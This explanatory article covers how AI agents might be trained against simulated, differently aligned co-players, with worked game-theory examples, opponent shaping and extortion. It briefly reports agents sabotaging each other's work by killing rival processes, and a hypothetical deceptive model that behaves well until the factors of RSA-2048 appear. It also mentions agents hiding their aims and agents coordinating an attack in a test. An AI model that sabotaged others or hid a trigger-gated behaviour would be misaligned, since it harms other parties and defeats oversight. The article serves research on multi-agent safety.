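# Simulating Differently Aligned Agents in Training to Prepare AI Systems for Mixed Deployment

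## Mixed deployment and the agents missing from training

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions over several steps in pursuit of a goal, usually on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Developers now release agents into markets, codebases and online platforms where they meet agents that other companies built for other principals. This is called mixed deployment. In most training, however, an agent practises alone, with copies of itself, or with partners its own developer made. Some researchers want to close this gap by adding simulated agents that are capable and have different values to the training environment, so that a new agent learns to deal with them before it meets real ones. Others doubt that anyone can simulate such agents well enough, or think there are better ways to prepare.

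Suppose two AI agents are negotiating the price per kilo of a coffee purchase. One works for a chain of cafés that would pay up to $12, and the other works for a roaster that gains from anything above $8. Both firms prefer any price in between to no deal, but within that range one firm's gain is the other's loss. The situation is therefore mixed-motive, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Each agent is aligned with its own principal because it pursues what its firm wants, but the two agents are differently aligned because their firms want different things.

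### Other values, misalignment, competence and convention

An agent is misaligned when its goals differ from what its own developer or principal intended. Suppose the roaster's agent signs at $7 because its training rewarded closing deals regardless of margin. The roaster takes a loss because its agent is misaligned, but the café chain has no reason to complain. Whether or not the seller's agent is faithful to the roaster, it is a co-player (another agent whose actions affect the outcome) with different goals from the chain's agent, which has to cope with it.

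Two agents can have different goals even when one company made both. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assigned conflicting goals to three instances of the same model. Each had to translate the same piece of software into a different programming language, and none knew about the others. With every model tested, the instances soon mistook each other's work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it, for instance with scripts that kept killing rival processes. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled, while 98% of the runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

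An agent's competence is separate from its values. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings in December 2025, and the agents struck 186 deals that the owners then honoured. In parallel runs conducted only for study, some participants got a weaker model. A strong agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a weak one sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. The weak agent had the same goal but was worse at reaching it. A developer who adds a weaker model to the training environment has therefore simulated a poor negotiator rather than one with different values.

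The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside, since the roaster's agent might also have signed at $7 because it miscalculated. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between buyer and seller agents built on nine large language models (LLMs). The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of cases, while the strongest group never did.

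Agents can also differ in convention. A convention is one of several workable ways to settle an interaction, and it succeeds only if the parties use the same one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of a coffee order with the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 7 March, but an agent that puts the day first will plan for 3 July. Both agents are trying to get the coffee delivered on time, and each handles dates correctly under its own convention.

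In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced a clash of this kind. They fine-tuned one model on the American rule that drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian practice of pulling to the left, then put both on the same simulated road. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. The models were old even then (GPT-3.5) and the experimenters built in the clash, so the figures don't estimate how often such failures happen. They do show that competent agents with a shared goal can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues call a failure between agents with the same goal "miscoordination". They reserve "conflict" for mixed-motive situations in which the parties miss an outcome that would have been better for one and no worse for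 the other.

Real agents mix these differences. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, each model also bargained with a copy of itself under a common set of instructions, and the buyer's average share of the joint gain was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Skill does not explain this pattern, since Qwen's strongest model was highly capable but kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to other companies' models. The pattern looks more like a built-in convention about how to split the gain. A principal's instructions can easily override that convention, and can matter much more than which company made the agent. How patient the instructions told each side to be explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment produced.

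### What training maximises

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, the environment gives a numerical reward, and an algorithm changes the agent so that choices leading to more reward become more likely. The return is the sum of the rewards from one encounter.

The algorithm changes the agent's policy, the rule that maps what the agent has seen to what it does next. The policy is usually a neural network. Nobody writes it by hand, and it comes to fit whatever situations occur in training.

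When an encounter involves a second agent, the return depends on that agent's policy too, so training has to include one. The easiest source is the agent being trained. In self-play, it trains against current or past copies of itself, so it always has an opponent of about its own strength. Self-play helped make AlphaGo superhuman at Go. But Go is a two-player game of pure opposition, and in such games an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does, as Hammond and colleagues point out. Mixed-motive games often have many incompatible solutions, and practice with copies gives an agent little reason to learn any but its own. In Liang and Xu's study, for example, Google's models split the gains about evenly with their copies, but the strongest of them took 67% of the gains when it bought from other companies' models.

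A developer can instead assemble a co-player pool, which is the set of agents a trainee meets in training and how often it meets each one. The pool may include simple scripts, older versions of the trainee, other companies' models, or agents trained to have particular goals. Self-play is the special case in which the pool contains only copies of the trainee.

The problem of mixed deployment then takes a short formal statement. Write π for the trainee's policy, σ for a co-player's, and R(π, σ) for the trainee's average return when the two meet. If a share P(σ) of the training pool plays σ, training searches for the policy π that maximises

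T(π) = Σ P(σ) · R(π, σ),

where the sum runs over all co-players. After release, the co-players come in other proportions, Q(σ), and the agent earns

D(π) = Σ Q(σ) · R(π, σ).

The policy's return against each co-player is the same in training and deployment, but the weights on the co-players differ, so the expected return changes by Σ [Q(σ) − P(σ)] · R(π, σ). If a co-player is missing from training, P(σ) is zero, so the trainee's return against it had no influence on the policy, however common that co-player is in deployment.

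### A worked example

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, a mixed-motive situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose the game runs for ten rounds and each pool contains three kinds of player. Unconditional cooperators always cooperate and defectors always defect. Tit-for-tat players cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move. The training pool is 80% cooperators, 10% defectors and 10% tit-for-tat. The deployment pool is 10% cooperators, 10% defectors and 80% tit-for-tat.

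| Trainee's policy | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against tit-for-tat | Average in training pool | Average in deployment pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 42.4 | 17.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Probe, then adapt | 50 | 10 | 29 | 43.9 | 29.2 |

The first two rows compare always defecting with tit-for-tat. Always defecting earns 5 points in each of ten rounds from a cooperator. From a tit-for-tat player it earns 5 once and then 1 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 14. Its average in training is 0.8 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 14 = 42.4, compared with 27.9 for tit-for-tat, so a trainee that can choose between these two policies will learn to defect. In deployment, always defecting averages 17.2, while tit-for-tat would still have averaged 27.9. The formula for the change explains the difference. Seventy percentage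 points of weight move from cooperators to tit-for-tat players. Always defecting earns 36 points less from tit-for-tat players, so its average falls by 0.7 × 36 = 25.2 points. Tit-for-tat earns 30 from both, so its average doesn't change.

Note that the trainee did meet tit-for-tat players in training. They were just too rare for the losses against them to count.

A neural network can do better than either policy because it can use the full history of the encounter. The third row of the table shows one such policy, which defects in the first two rounds. The trainee keeps defecting if the other player defected at once, which identifies a defector, or cooperated both times, which identifies a cooperator. If the other player cooperated and then defected, the trainee takes it for tit-for-tat and cooperates from the third round until the last, when it defects. This policy beats both simpler ones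 in both pools, which supports training against a varied pool. The proportions can change a great deal without ruining the performance of a trainee that has learned to recognise which type of player it faces.

A player that neither pool contains might cooperate until the first defection and then defect for good. The probing policy would mistake this player for tit-for-tat, cooperate for seven rounds while it kept defecting, and finish with 7 points. Always defecting would have earned 14 and tit-for-tat 30. Although the probing policy is the most sophisticated of the three, it scores lowest because it learned to distinguish only the three kinds of player it trained with. Much of the disagreement over simulated co-players is about how often a deployed agent will meet a player missing from its training, and whether a developer could have anticipated that player.

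The example also makes the developer's task easier by specifying the deployment pool. For a real product, nobody knows Q, and it changes over time. As Hammond and colleagues note, other agents and their designers have every incentive to keep adapting to the agents they face.

### Where the question came from

In 2020, Jesse Clifton, a researcher on conflict and cooperation between AI systems, asked how developers would train systems to deal with those from other labs, and listed four possible sources of co-players for training. Developers could train against copies of other labs' agents, perhaps with private information masked. They could train their agents together in a simulator that each developer can access. They could use copies of the agent being trained. Or they could design a distribution of co-player policies to have certain properties, though Clifton left open what those properties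 should be.

The first two sources depend on rivals' help, and people disagreed from the start about whether they would give it. Copies of the trainee are easy to get, but on their own they add no other values to the training. The engineered distribution is therefore the only source of differently aligned co-players that a developer can set up alone. But intelligent agents with a different alignment are hard to simulate during training, as Akbir Khan noted in his 2022 post *Why multi-agent safety is important*.

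### Mixed deployment today

The clearest commercial examples are in pricing. According to Reid and colleagues, major retailers now run systems that change their prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices on Amazon's marketplace. These systems act for rival sellers. The coffee negotiation goes slightly beyond documented practice. Agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, within limits Walmart sets, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Reid and colleagues regard adding an agent on the suppliers' side as a near-term extension of this system.

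Agents built on language models already meet in large numbers on Moltbook, a social network that opened in late January 2026 and lets only AI agents post. Its home page soon showed a count of more than 2.8 million agents. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes them as agents that have other jobs, such as personal assistance and coding, and run on various software frameworks. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes the site as a natural laboratory for interactions that researchers had previously studied mainly in controlled simulations. The same paper finds far more social output than social substance there, so Moltbook is better evidence that agents with different operators now meet than that these meetings matter much.

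An agent in mixed deployment may well face another agent that runs on the same underlying model but follows a different principal's instructions. Reid and colleagues expect organisations to draw on the same few commercial providers, and in Anthropic's market all 69 principals had a Claude agent. Some of the best-known multi-agent incidents of 2026 did not involve mixed deployment. For example, the agents that coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test were all OpenAI's.

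In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. They first call for ways to generate diverse populations of co-players accurately and efficiently, and to evaluate agents against them. Developers already check whether an agent copes with new environments, and the report recommends doing the same for new co-players, including hostile ones and ones that do not learn as the agent does. It warns that a negotiating agent trained against counterparts with overly similar tactics could be catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high. It also calls for training environments that include rare, high-stakes situations, and for studies of how well simulations match real deployments. Large populations of the most advanced agents would cost too much to simulate, so the report suggests that smaller models,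 fine-tuned for a restricted domain, might stand in for them.

Most of this concerns testing. A more speculative idea in the report is to use diverse co-players in training, as a curriculum that builds cooperative skills.

Since then, developers have moved towards multi-agent training, but not towards training with diverse agents. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), the research group Epoch AI described products that run several instances of one developer's model on a shared task, often using prompts to coordinate them. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation reviewed what the leading labs had made public and found evidence of only one kind of multi-agent training, in which agents learn to work as subordinates of a coordinating agent. Apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5, Anderson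 found only one multi-agent evaluation in the labs' system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In that evaluation, Vending Bench Arena, agents run competing simulated businesses.

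## The case that differently aligned agents cannot be simulated well enough

Diverse co-players may be missing from training because good ones are too hard to make. Khan gave the reasons in a 2022 post that he called a "semi-adversarial collaboration" with Robert Kirk. They assume that a developer has already aligned its own agent, and ask what can still go wrong when it is deployed among other companies' agents.

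They argue that a released agent will meet agents it never trained with, some of them smarter than it is. To prepare it, the developer has to search for failures across combinations of world states and co-player behaviours, which are far more numerous than world states alone. Automatic searches find failures by lowering the trainee's reward, so they turn up wholly hostile co-players, although many real ones will be partly cooperative. Training against populations of agents, the obvious remedy, has worked mainly in games of skill.

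### Agents from outside the training pool

A developer who trains an agent in isolation treats everything the agent observes as part of the environment, whatever the cause. Khan compares this to a child getting wet in a playground. Rain and another child's water pistol have the same effect, but talking helps only against the water pistol.

Other agents also react to what they see, which creates situations that nobody thought to simulate. Suppose one online shop always charges 25% more than its rival, and the rival charges 1% less than the shop. Neither rule looks dangerous on its own, but together they raise prices by about 24% each round, and more than eightfold in ten rounds. Khan mentions a real episode of this kind with book prices on Amazon.

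This premise does not depend on the state of AI in 2022, because as long as companies keep releasing agents, every agent will meet some that did not exist during its training. But a new agent doesn't necessarily behave in a new way. If the roaster switches to an agent that haggles like its old one, the café chain's agent is no worse prepared. So the premise establishes that surprises can happen, but not how often they do.

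Simulating smarter co-players is hardest for the developer of the most capable model, who has nothing stronger to train it against. Other developers could in principle use a stronger model. A partial substitute is to give the co-player an advantage. *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023) trains an agent on pairs of environments and co-players, and its theory assumes that the co-players know everything about the environment while the trainee sees only part of it. In the coffee negotiation, a developer could show the supplier's agent the chain's secret limit of $12. That would imitate a better-informed opponent, but not one with tactics that no current model would think of.

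### Relaxed adversarial training

Khan and Kirk argue mainly against relaxed adversarial training, which they describe as the most discussed remedy for failures in unfamiliar situations. It developed from ordinary adversarial training, in which an adversary (a person or another AI system) looks for inputs that make a model misbehave, and the developer trains the model on them. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried this on a system that had to generate text without describing injuries.

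The adversary in this method has to produce the input that triggers the bad behaviour, and sometimes it can't. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives an example from Paul Christiano, who proposed the relaxed version. RSA-2048 is a huge number whose two prime factors nobody knew. A deceptive model could behave well until it saw those factors and then misbehave. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but the adversary has no way to find them, so it would never trigger the bad behaviour in training.

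Christiano's solution is to let the adversary describe a class of situations, such as "inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048", without constructing one. An overseer, for example a human who can consult the model, then judges how likely such a situation is after release and how likely the model is to misbehave in it. Write α for a description. Hubinger approximates the probability of unacceptable behaviour in deployment as

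max over α of P(α) · P(unacceptable | α),

and uses the result as a penalty in training. Suppose a supplier's agent offers the café chain's agent a competitor's confidential prices in 2% of negotiations, and the chain's agent would accept 30% of the time. This description scores 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006. If no other description scores higher, the penalty is 0.6%, and training lowers it by making the agent less willing to accept.

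Co-players make every part of this calculation harder. The adversary now has to describe a behaviour as well as a state of the world, for example that a frost has ruined part of the harvest and the supplier's agent is inventing a rival bidder. To judge how likely this is, the overseer has to forecast what agents other companies will build, and companies publish little about theirs. The overseer also has to predict the whole negotiation to judge whether the chain's agent would misbehave, because each message from the supplier's agent depends on what the chain's agent wrote before. That requires something close to a working model of the supplier's agent, which the description was meant to avoid having to build.

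The formula can also understate the danger when many kinds of co-player each cause a few failures. If each of a hundred kinds causes failures in 0.1% of negotiations, the total failure rate is 10%, but the highest score is only 0.1% unless the adversary finds a description that covers them all.

Hubinger lists other AI systems among the hard cases because they could identify the situations in which a model misbehaves. Situations that would almost never arise by chance may then become common because somebody profits from them. The proposal also depends on seeing inside a model well enough to verify it, but a developer can't inspect a rival's agent as it can its own.

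These difficulties are a weaker objection to simulation in general than to relaxed adversarial training, which aims for something close to a guarantee against unacceptable behaviour. Hubinger doesn't count honest mistakes as unacceptable. A café chain that wants its agent to stop overpaying needs only simulated suppliers that make the agent better on average.

### The size of the search

Even a small game with a fixed environment has an enormous number of possible co-players. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a co-player needs a move for every sequence of moves the other player might have made so far, and there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 such sequences. With two choices for each, and counting only co-players that never act at random, there are 2^1023 possible co-players, a number with 308 digits.

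A developer can't reliably find the hardest combinations by searching environments and co-players separately. Samvelyan and colleagues show this with a small example of four environments and three co-players. They measure regret, the difference between the best return available in a situation and the return the trainee gets. Combining the environment and the co-player with the highest average regret gives a regret of 0.4. The worst pair has a regret of 0.6, though its environment and co-player both have lower average regret. In laser tag, for instance, an open field may be hardest against an opponent that attacks head-on, and winding corridors against a defensive one. Searching over pairs of one environment and one co-player may not be enough, since Anderson points out that a group of agents can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has.

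Random sampling is a poor way to find the co-players that cause failures. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Adam Gleave described a simulated penalty kick in which a goalkeeper behaving in one very specific way could make a normally stable kicker fall over. A goalkeeper that moved at random looked much the same but didn't have this effect. Fixing the failures a developer does find also may not fix the rest. Casper, Schulze and colleagues write in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) that adversarial training struggles with failures that differ from the attacks it used.

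The raw count overstates the problem, though, because most of the 2^1023 players serve no intelligible purpose and nobody would build them. Real co-players have goals, and a few facts about a co-player can predict much of what it does, as patience did in Liang and Xu's negotiations. Specifying a co-player's goal is also easier than in 2022, when researchers mostly trained game-playing co-players from scratch. A developer can now give a language model a goal in a sentence, as Anthropic did with its three translating agents, though the model may not pursue it faithfully or well.

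No advance in AI will make coverage complete, however. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learning method can reliably cooperate with every partner that adapts. In one example, there are two possible partners. Each will cooperate for 2 points a round, but each expects a different opening move. After a wrong move, the partner switches permanently to a safe fallback worth 1 point a round. A player who doesn't know which partner it has can guarantee an average of at most 1.5 points, by choosing its opening move at random. The proof extends to more forgiving partners, which always return to cooperating if the player sticks to one action for long enough. Such a partner can keep lengthening the time this takes, so the player never learns which action is best.

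These results describe the worst case, and a developer who knows which partners are common can do better. If 90% of partners expect the first opening move, a player who always makes it averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 points. So although a developer can't prepare an agent for every possible partner, they may still prepare it well for the likely ones.

### Hostile and partly cooperative co-players

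An automatic search for co-players that cause trouble needs a way to measure trouble, and the obvious choice is low reward for the trainee. Khan and Kirk object that in a mixed-motive game this measure produces co-players that refuse all cooperation, unlike most real co-players.

Such a search can miss opponents that the trainee could learn from, as a ten-round prisoner's dilemma shows. If the trainee always defects, a search for low reward picks an opponent that also always defects. Nobody can earn more than 10 points against that opponent, so the trainee has nothing to learn from it. The search passes over a tit-for-tat player, against which the trainee earns 14 points but could earn 32 by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last.

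This objection applies to any search that minimises reward, however good AI becomes, but developers can search for high regret instead. In this example, that search would pick the tit-for-tat player. Samvelyan and colleagues search for regret, although they have to estimate the best possible return. A co-player that causes high regret can still be unrealistic. For example, no roaster would build a supplier's agent that halves its price for any buyer who mentions herons, but such an agent would cause high regret.

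### Beyond games of skill

In a game of skill, strategies can be roughly ranked from weak to strong, so an agent that trains against ever stronger opponents gets better against almost everyone. Negotiation strategies can't be ranked this way. A seller's agent that never goes below $11.50 does very well against a timid buyer but gets no deal from a buyer that never goes above $8.50.

Samvelyan and colleagues used population training to teach agents to play laser tag and race cars. Their agents beat specialists that had trained only on the test level or track, even though the agents themselves had never seen it. But the co-players in the pool were frozen earlier versions of the trainee, both games were competitive, and the paper left cooperative and mixed-motive games to future work. Population training leaves gaps even in games of skill. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning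 Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, warns that superhuman game-playing systems remain highly vulnerable to opponents built to exploit them.

This premise depends more than the other three on the state of research in 2022. Researchers have since applied multi-agent training to language models. In *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*, Natasha Jaques criticises current safety training for treating users as a static environment when they adapt. She reports using multi-agent reinforcement learning to find a model's weaknesses and make it safer. This training still pits an attacker against a defender, so it doesn't show that multi-agent training works for bargaining.

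### What an adequate simulation needs

The argument implies six requirements for simulated co-players. We can see why each one matters by imagining that the café chain's agent trains against simulated suppliers that meet all the requirements except that one.

Simulated suppliers need a goal that differs from the trainee's, and they must pursue it even when that is awkward. Suppose they are instructed to sell high but run on a model so accommodating that it lowers its price whenever a buyer pleads a tight budget. The chain's agent learns to plead, and when a real supplier's agent ignores the plea, the chain pays close to its $12 limit.

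The simulated agents also need *competence comparable to the trainee's*. A supplier's agent may want a high price and still overlook a clause that makes it pay for shipping. If the chain's agent trains against agents like this, it learns to hide costs in long contracts. A capable agent would find the clause and break off the talks. If the real co-players will be smarter than the trainee, comparable competence is only a minimum.

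Without *adaptation during the encounter*, a simulated supplier might cut its price by 50 cents every round whatever the buyer does, which teaches the chain's agent to wait. A real supplier's agent would notice the waiting and hold its price. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows how hard prediction becomes when both sides adapt and neither knows how much the other values the prizes. In its example, two players each turn a coin to heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If the first player predicts the second's move and acts on the prediction, the second can anticipate this and change its move, which makes the prediction wrong. The paper proves that in games like this, at least one of two perfectly rational players never learns to predict the other, whatever learning rules they use.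 An agent can do well without exact predictions, so the theorem doesn't rule out useful training, but suppliers that never react would give the trainee no practice with agents that adapt to it.

Khan and Kirk note that after release it is hard to tell a well-aligned agent from one that only appears to be. Simulated suppliers must therefore be able to conceal their aims. If they bargain hard but always state their lowest price truthfully when asked, the chain's agent learns to ask and to believe the answer. When a real supplier's agent would accept $8 but says its lowest price is $11, the chain pays $11.

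The pool as a whole must *cover the co-players the agent is likely to meet*. Suppose every simulated supplier responds to a very low bid by haggling, so the chain's agent learns to open at $5. If many real suppliers stop dealing with anyone who bids below cost, the chain loses them for good, even if each simulated supplier was realistic.

Finally, the co-players have to appear in training at *realistic frequencies*, and a search for hostile ones will make them too common. Suppose that inspecting a delivery costs the chain $300, that a cheating supplier costs it $5,000 if nobody inspects, and that the agent can't tell in advance who will cheat. Inspection then saves money only if more than 6% of suppliers cheat. If 20% of the suppliers in training cheat, the agent learns to inspect every delivery. If only 1% of real suppliers cheat, it then spends $300 per delivery to avoid an average loss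 of $50.

Including co-players in the wrong proportions during training is easier to correct than leaving some out. A developer who learns the real proportions can multiply the weight of each training encounter by the co-player's share in deployment divided by its share in training. This doesn't work for a co-player missing from the training pool, because there are no encounters with it to reweight.

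## The case that training against simulated co-players can work

Two research groups have trained self-interested agents to cooperate, using simulated co-players that meet few of these six requirements. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google, 2026) keeps ordinary reinforcement learning and varies the pool of co-players. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, 2025) trains language models against current and past versions of themselves and changes the learning rule. If either group is right, a developer may not need realistic copies of rivals' agents, because it may be enough for the trainee to learn how to respond to whatever its partner does.

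Both groups study social dilemmas, in which ordinary training tends to end in mutual defection. They draw on the same earlier research on agents that influence how other agents learn.

### Opponent shaping

When two untrained reinforcement learners meet in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each responds to the other more or less at random, so neither gains by cooperating, and both learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate.

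Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method, LOLA, that takes the co-player's learning into account. It began a line of work called opponent shaping, in which an agent acts, or learns to act, so as to influence how its co-player learns or adapts. Write V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the trainee's expected return, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the adjustable numbers (the parameters) in the trainee's and the co-player's policies. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner adjusts θ₁ to increase its return after the co-player's next learning step:

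V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂, with Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here V₂ is the co-player's own return, Δθ₂ is the step the co-player takes to increase that return, and η sets the size of the step. The trainee can't choose Δθ₂, but its policy affects which steps increase V₂. If the trainee reciprocates, cooperation raises V₂, so the co-player's next step is towards cooperation, which benefits the trainee.

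In Foerster and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 point per round and mutual defection gives −2. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA learners −1.06. The LOLA pairs played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the ordinary pairs. When a LOLA learner played an ordinary learner, it averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. The LOLA learner did better than its partner, but the partner also did better than ordinary learners did with each other.

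LOLA has serious limitations. It needs the co-player's parameters, which a company won't give to its competitors. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating them from behaviour, in a game where two agents collect coloured coins and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Agents given the true parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time, but agents that had to estimate them did so only about 60% of the time. LOLA also assumes that the co-player is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. Finally, the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

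### Extortion

Shaping doesn't have to be friendly. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force an unequal split on the other. They used the same points as the earlier worked example: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 otherwise. Call a player's average score above 1 its surplus, since both players can get 1 by defecting. One of Press and Dyson's strategies secures three times the other player's surplus in the long run, whatever the other player does. It needs to remember only the last round:

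| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Expected change from its last move | Its surplus minus three times the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns show why the strategy works. The changes in the third column, which counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, average zero over a long game because the extortioner can't keep cooperating more and more, or less and less, forever. Each entry in the last column is 26 times the one beside it in the third, so the last column also averages zero. The extortioner's average surplus is therefore exactly three times the other player's.

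The other player's best response is to cooperate in every round. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73 points per round, while the other player averages 7 × 3/11 = 1.91. The other player gets less than the extortioner, but more than the 1 point per round it would earn by always defecting.

A learner that simply follows its own score will therefore give in. Press and Dyson simulated such learners against a harsher strategy that takes a surplus five times the other player's, and every learner they tried eventually gave in completely. A player that realises it is facing a strategist can instead refuse to cooperate, which hurts both players, and hope for a better offer.

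Extortion works badly against itself. The mathematics website The Aperiodical points out that two players who both use the fixed extortion strategy get stuck in constant defection, because neither cooperates again once both have defected. Extortion is also unstable in evolving populations, according to research reviewed in *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*.

The outcome is different if the extortioners keep learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained far-sighted agents that played many games in a row against the same ordinary learner and could see how their behaviour in one game changed what the learner did in the next. These agents learned to extort. When two of them trained against each other, both moved towards cooperation, because extortion gives the partner an incentive to cooperate more,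 and each was now extorting the other.

Far-sighted agents learned to cooperate with each other if the pool of agents also included ordinary learners, but never escaped mutual defection if it didn't. Meulemans and colleagues found the same pattern in a more complicated game, in which two agents harvest apples but also have to clean a river for the apples to keep growing. The far-sighted agents shared the cleaning fairly with each other but got ordinary learners to do most of it.

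### Variety in the pool

This method still needs two kinds of agent, one that learns quickly and one that learns slowly and watches the fast learner. Weis and colleagues argue that a varied pool makes this division unnecessary, because a trainee can play both roles at once.

The experiment is a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so each player gains 1 point per round if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. The trainee is a small neural network that can use the whole history of the game. It plays half its games against another learner of the same design, which is training at the same time, and the other half against simple co-players. Each simple co-player is defined by its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The experimenters draw these five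 probabilities at random between 0 and 1, so the pool includes players close to tit-for-tat, players that nearly always defect and many with no recognisable pattern. The trainee is not told which co-player it is facing. The experimenters ran the training ten times, each with a different random seed.

Most of the simple co-players give the trainee no reason to cooperate. The trainee loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 2 if the co-player cooperates in the next round. If the co-player's next move depends only on the trainee's last one, cooperating is worthwhile only when it raises the co-player's chance of cooperating by more than 50 percentage points. When the co-player's probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection are both random, this is true of one co-player in eight. Trainees mostly defected once they had recognised a simple co-player that was unlike tit-for-tat,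 and the cooperation that Weis and colleagues report is between learners.

They tested two training algorithms. One, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard form of reinforcement learning. The other, which they call Predictive Policy Improvement, starts from a network that predicts the whole course of a game, including the agent's own moves, the co-player's moves and the points. The agent then chooses its moves according to

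π(a | x) = p(a | x) · exp(β · Q(x, a)) / Z(x).

Here x is the history of the game, a is a possible move, and p(a | x) is the network's predicted probability that the agent will make that move. Q(x, a) is the number of points the agent can expect after making it, which the agent estimates by using the network to simulate the next 15 rounds many times. The constant β sets how strongly expected points influence the choice, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

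Suppose the network predicts that the agent will cooperate with probability 0.5, and the agent earns 10 points more in the imagined games after cooperating than after defecting. With β = 0.01, the value used in the experiment, the odds of cooperating rise by a factor of exp(0.1) ≈ 1.11, so the probability rises to about 0.525. The change is kept small because the agent plays the imagined games as it did before, so the estimates become unreliable if its policy changes a lot at once.

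The network first learns from 200,000 games between simple players. The agent then plays 20,000 games with the improved policy, and the experimenters retrain the network on all the games so far. They repeat this cycle 30 times. This kind of trainee simulates its co-players even during play, because it has to predict their replies to judge its own moves.

With both algorithms, the learners ended up cooperating with each other. Weis and colleagues then took the process apart to find out why.

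They first trained an agent only against the simple co-players. When they tested it against particular fixed strategies, it identified its co-player's strategy within a single game and switched to the best response, the policy that earns the most against that co-player. This is in-context learning, which means adapting within one encounter, from what has happened so far, without any change to the network's weights. The probing policy in the earlier worked example does something similar, but its rule was written by hand.

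An agent that adapts to whatever brings the most reward can also be extorted. The experimenters froze the adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to make cooperation just rewarding enough that the frozen one kept cooperating on unfair terms. Under A2C, the new agent averaged about 1.25 points per round, more than the 1 point available from mutual cooperation. Under Predictive Policy Improvement, it averaged about 0.9, which was still more than the frozen agent scored.

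Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two extortioners against each other. Within each game, both responded to the other's pressure by cooperating more, and training then reinforced the change. With Predictive Policy Improvement, this led to cooperation. The A2C pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, which the researchers attributed to unstable training.

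These effects occur together in the mixed pool. The simple co-players force the trainee to stay adaptable, which gives the other learner a reason to try to extort it. Since both learners are in the same position, this pressure pushes both towards cooperation.

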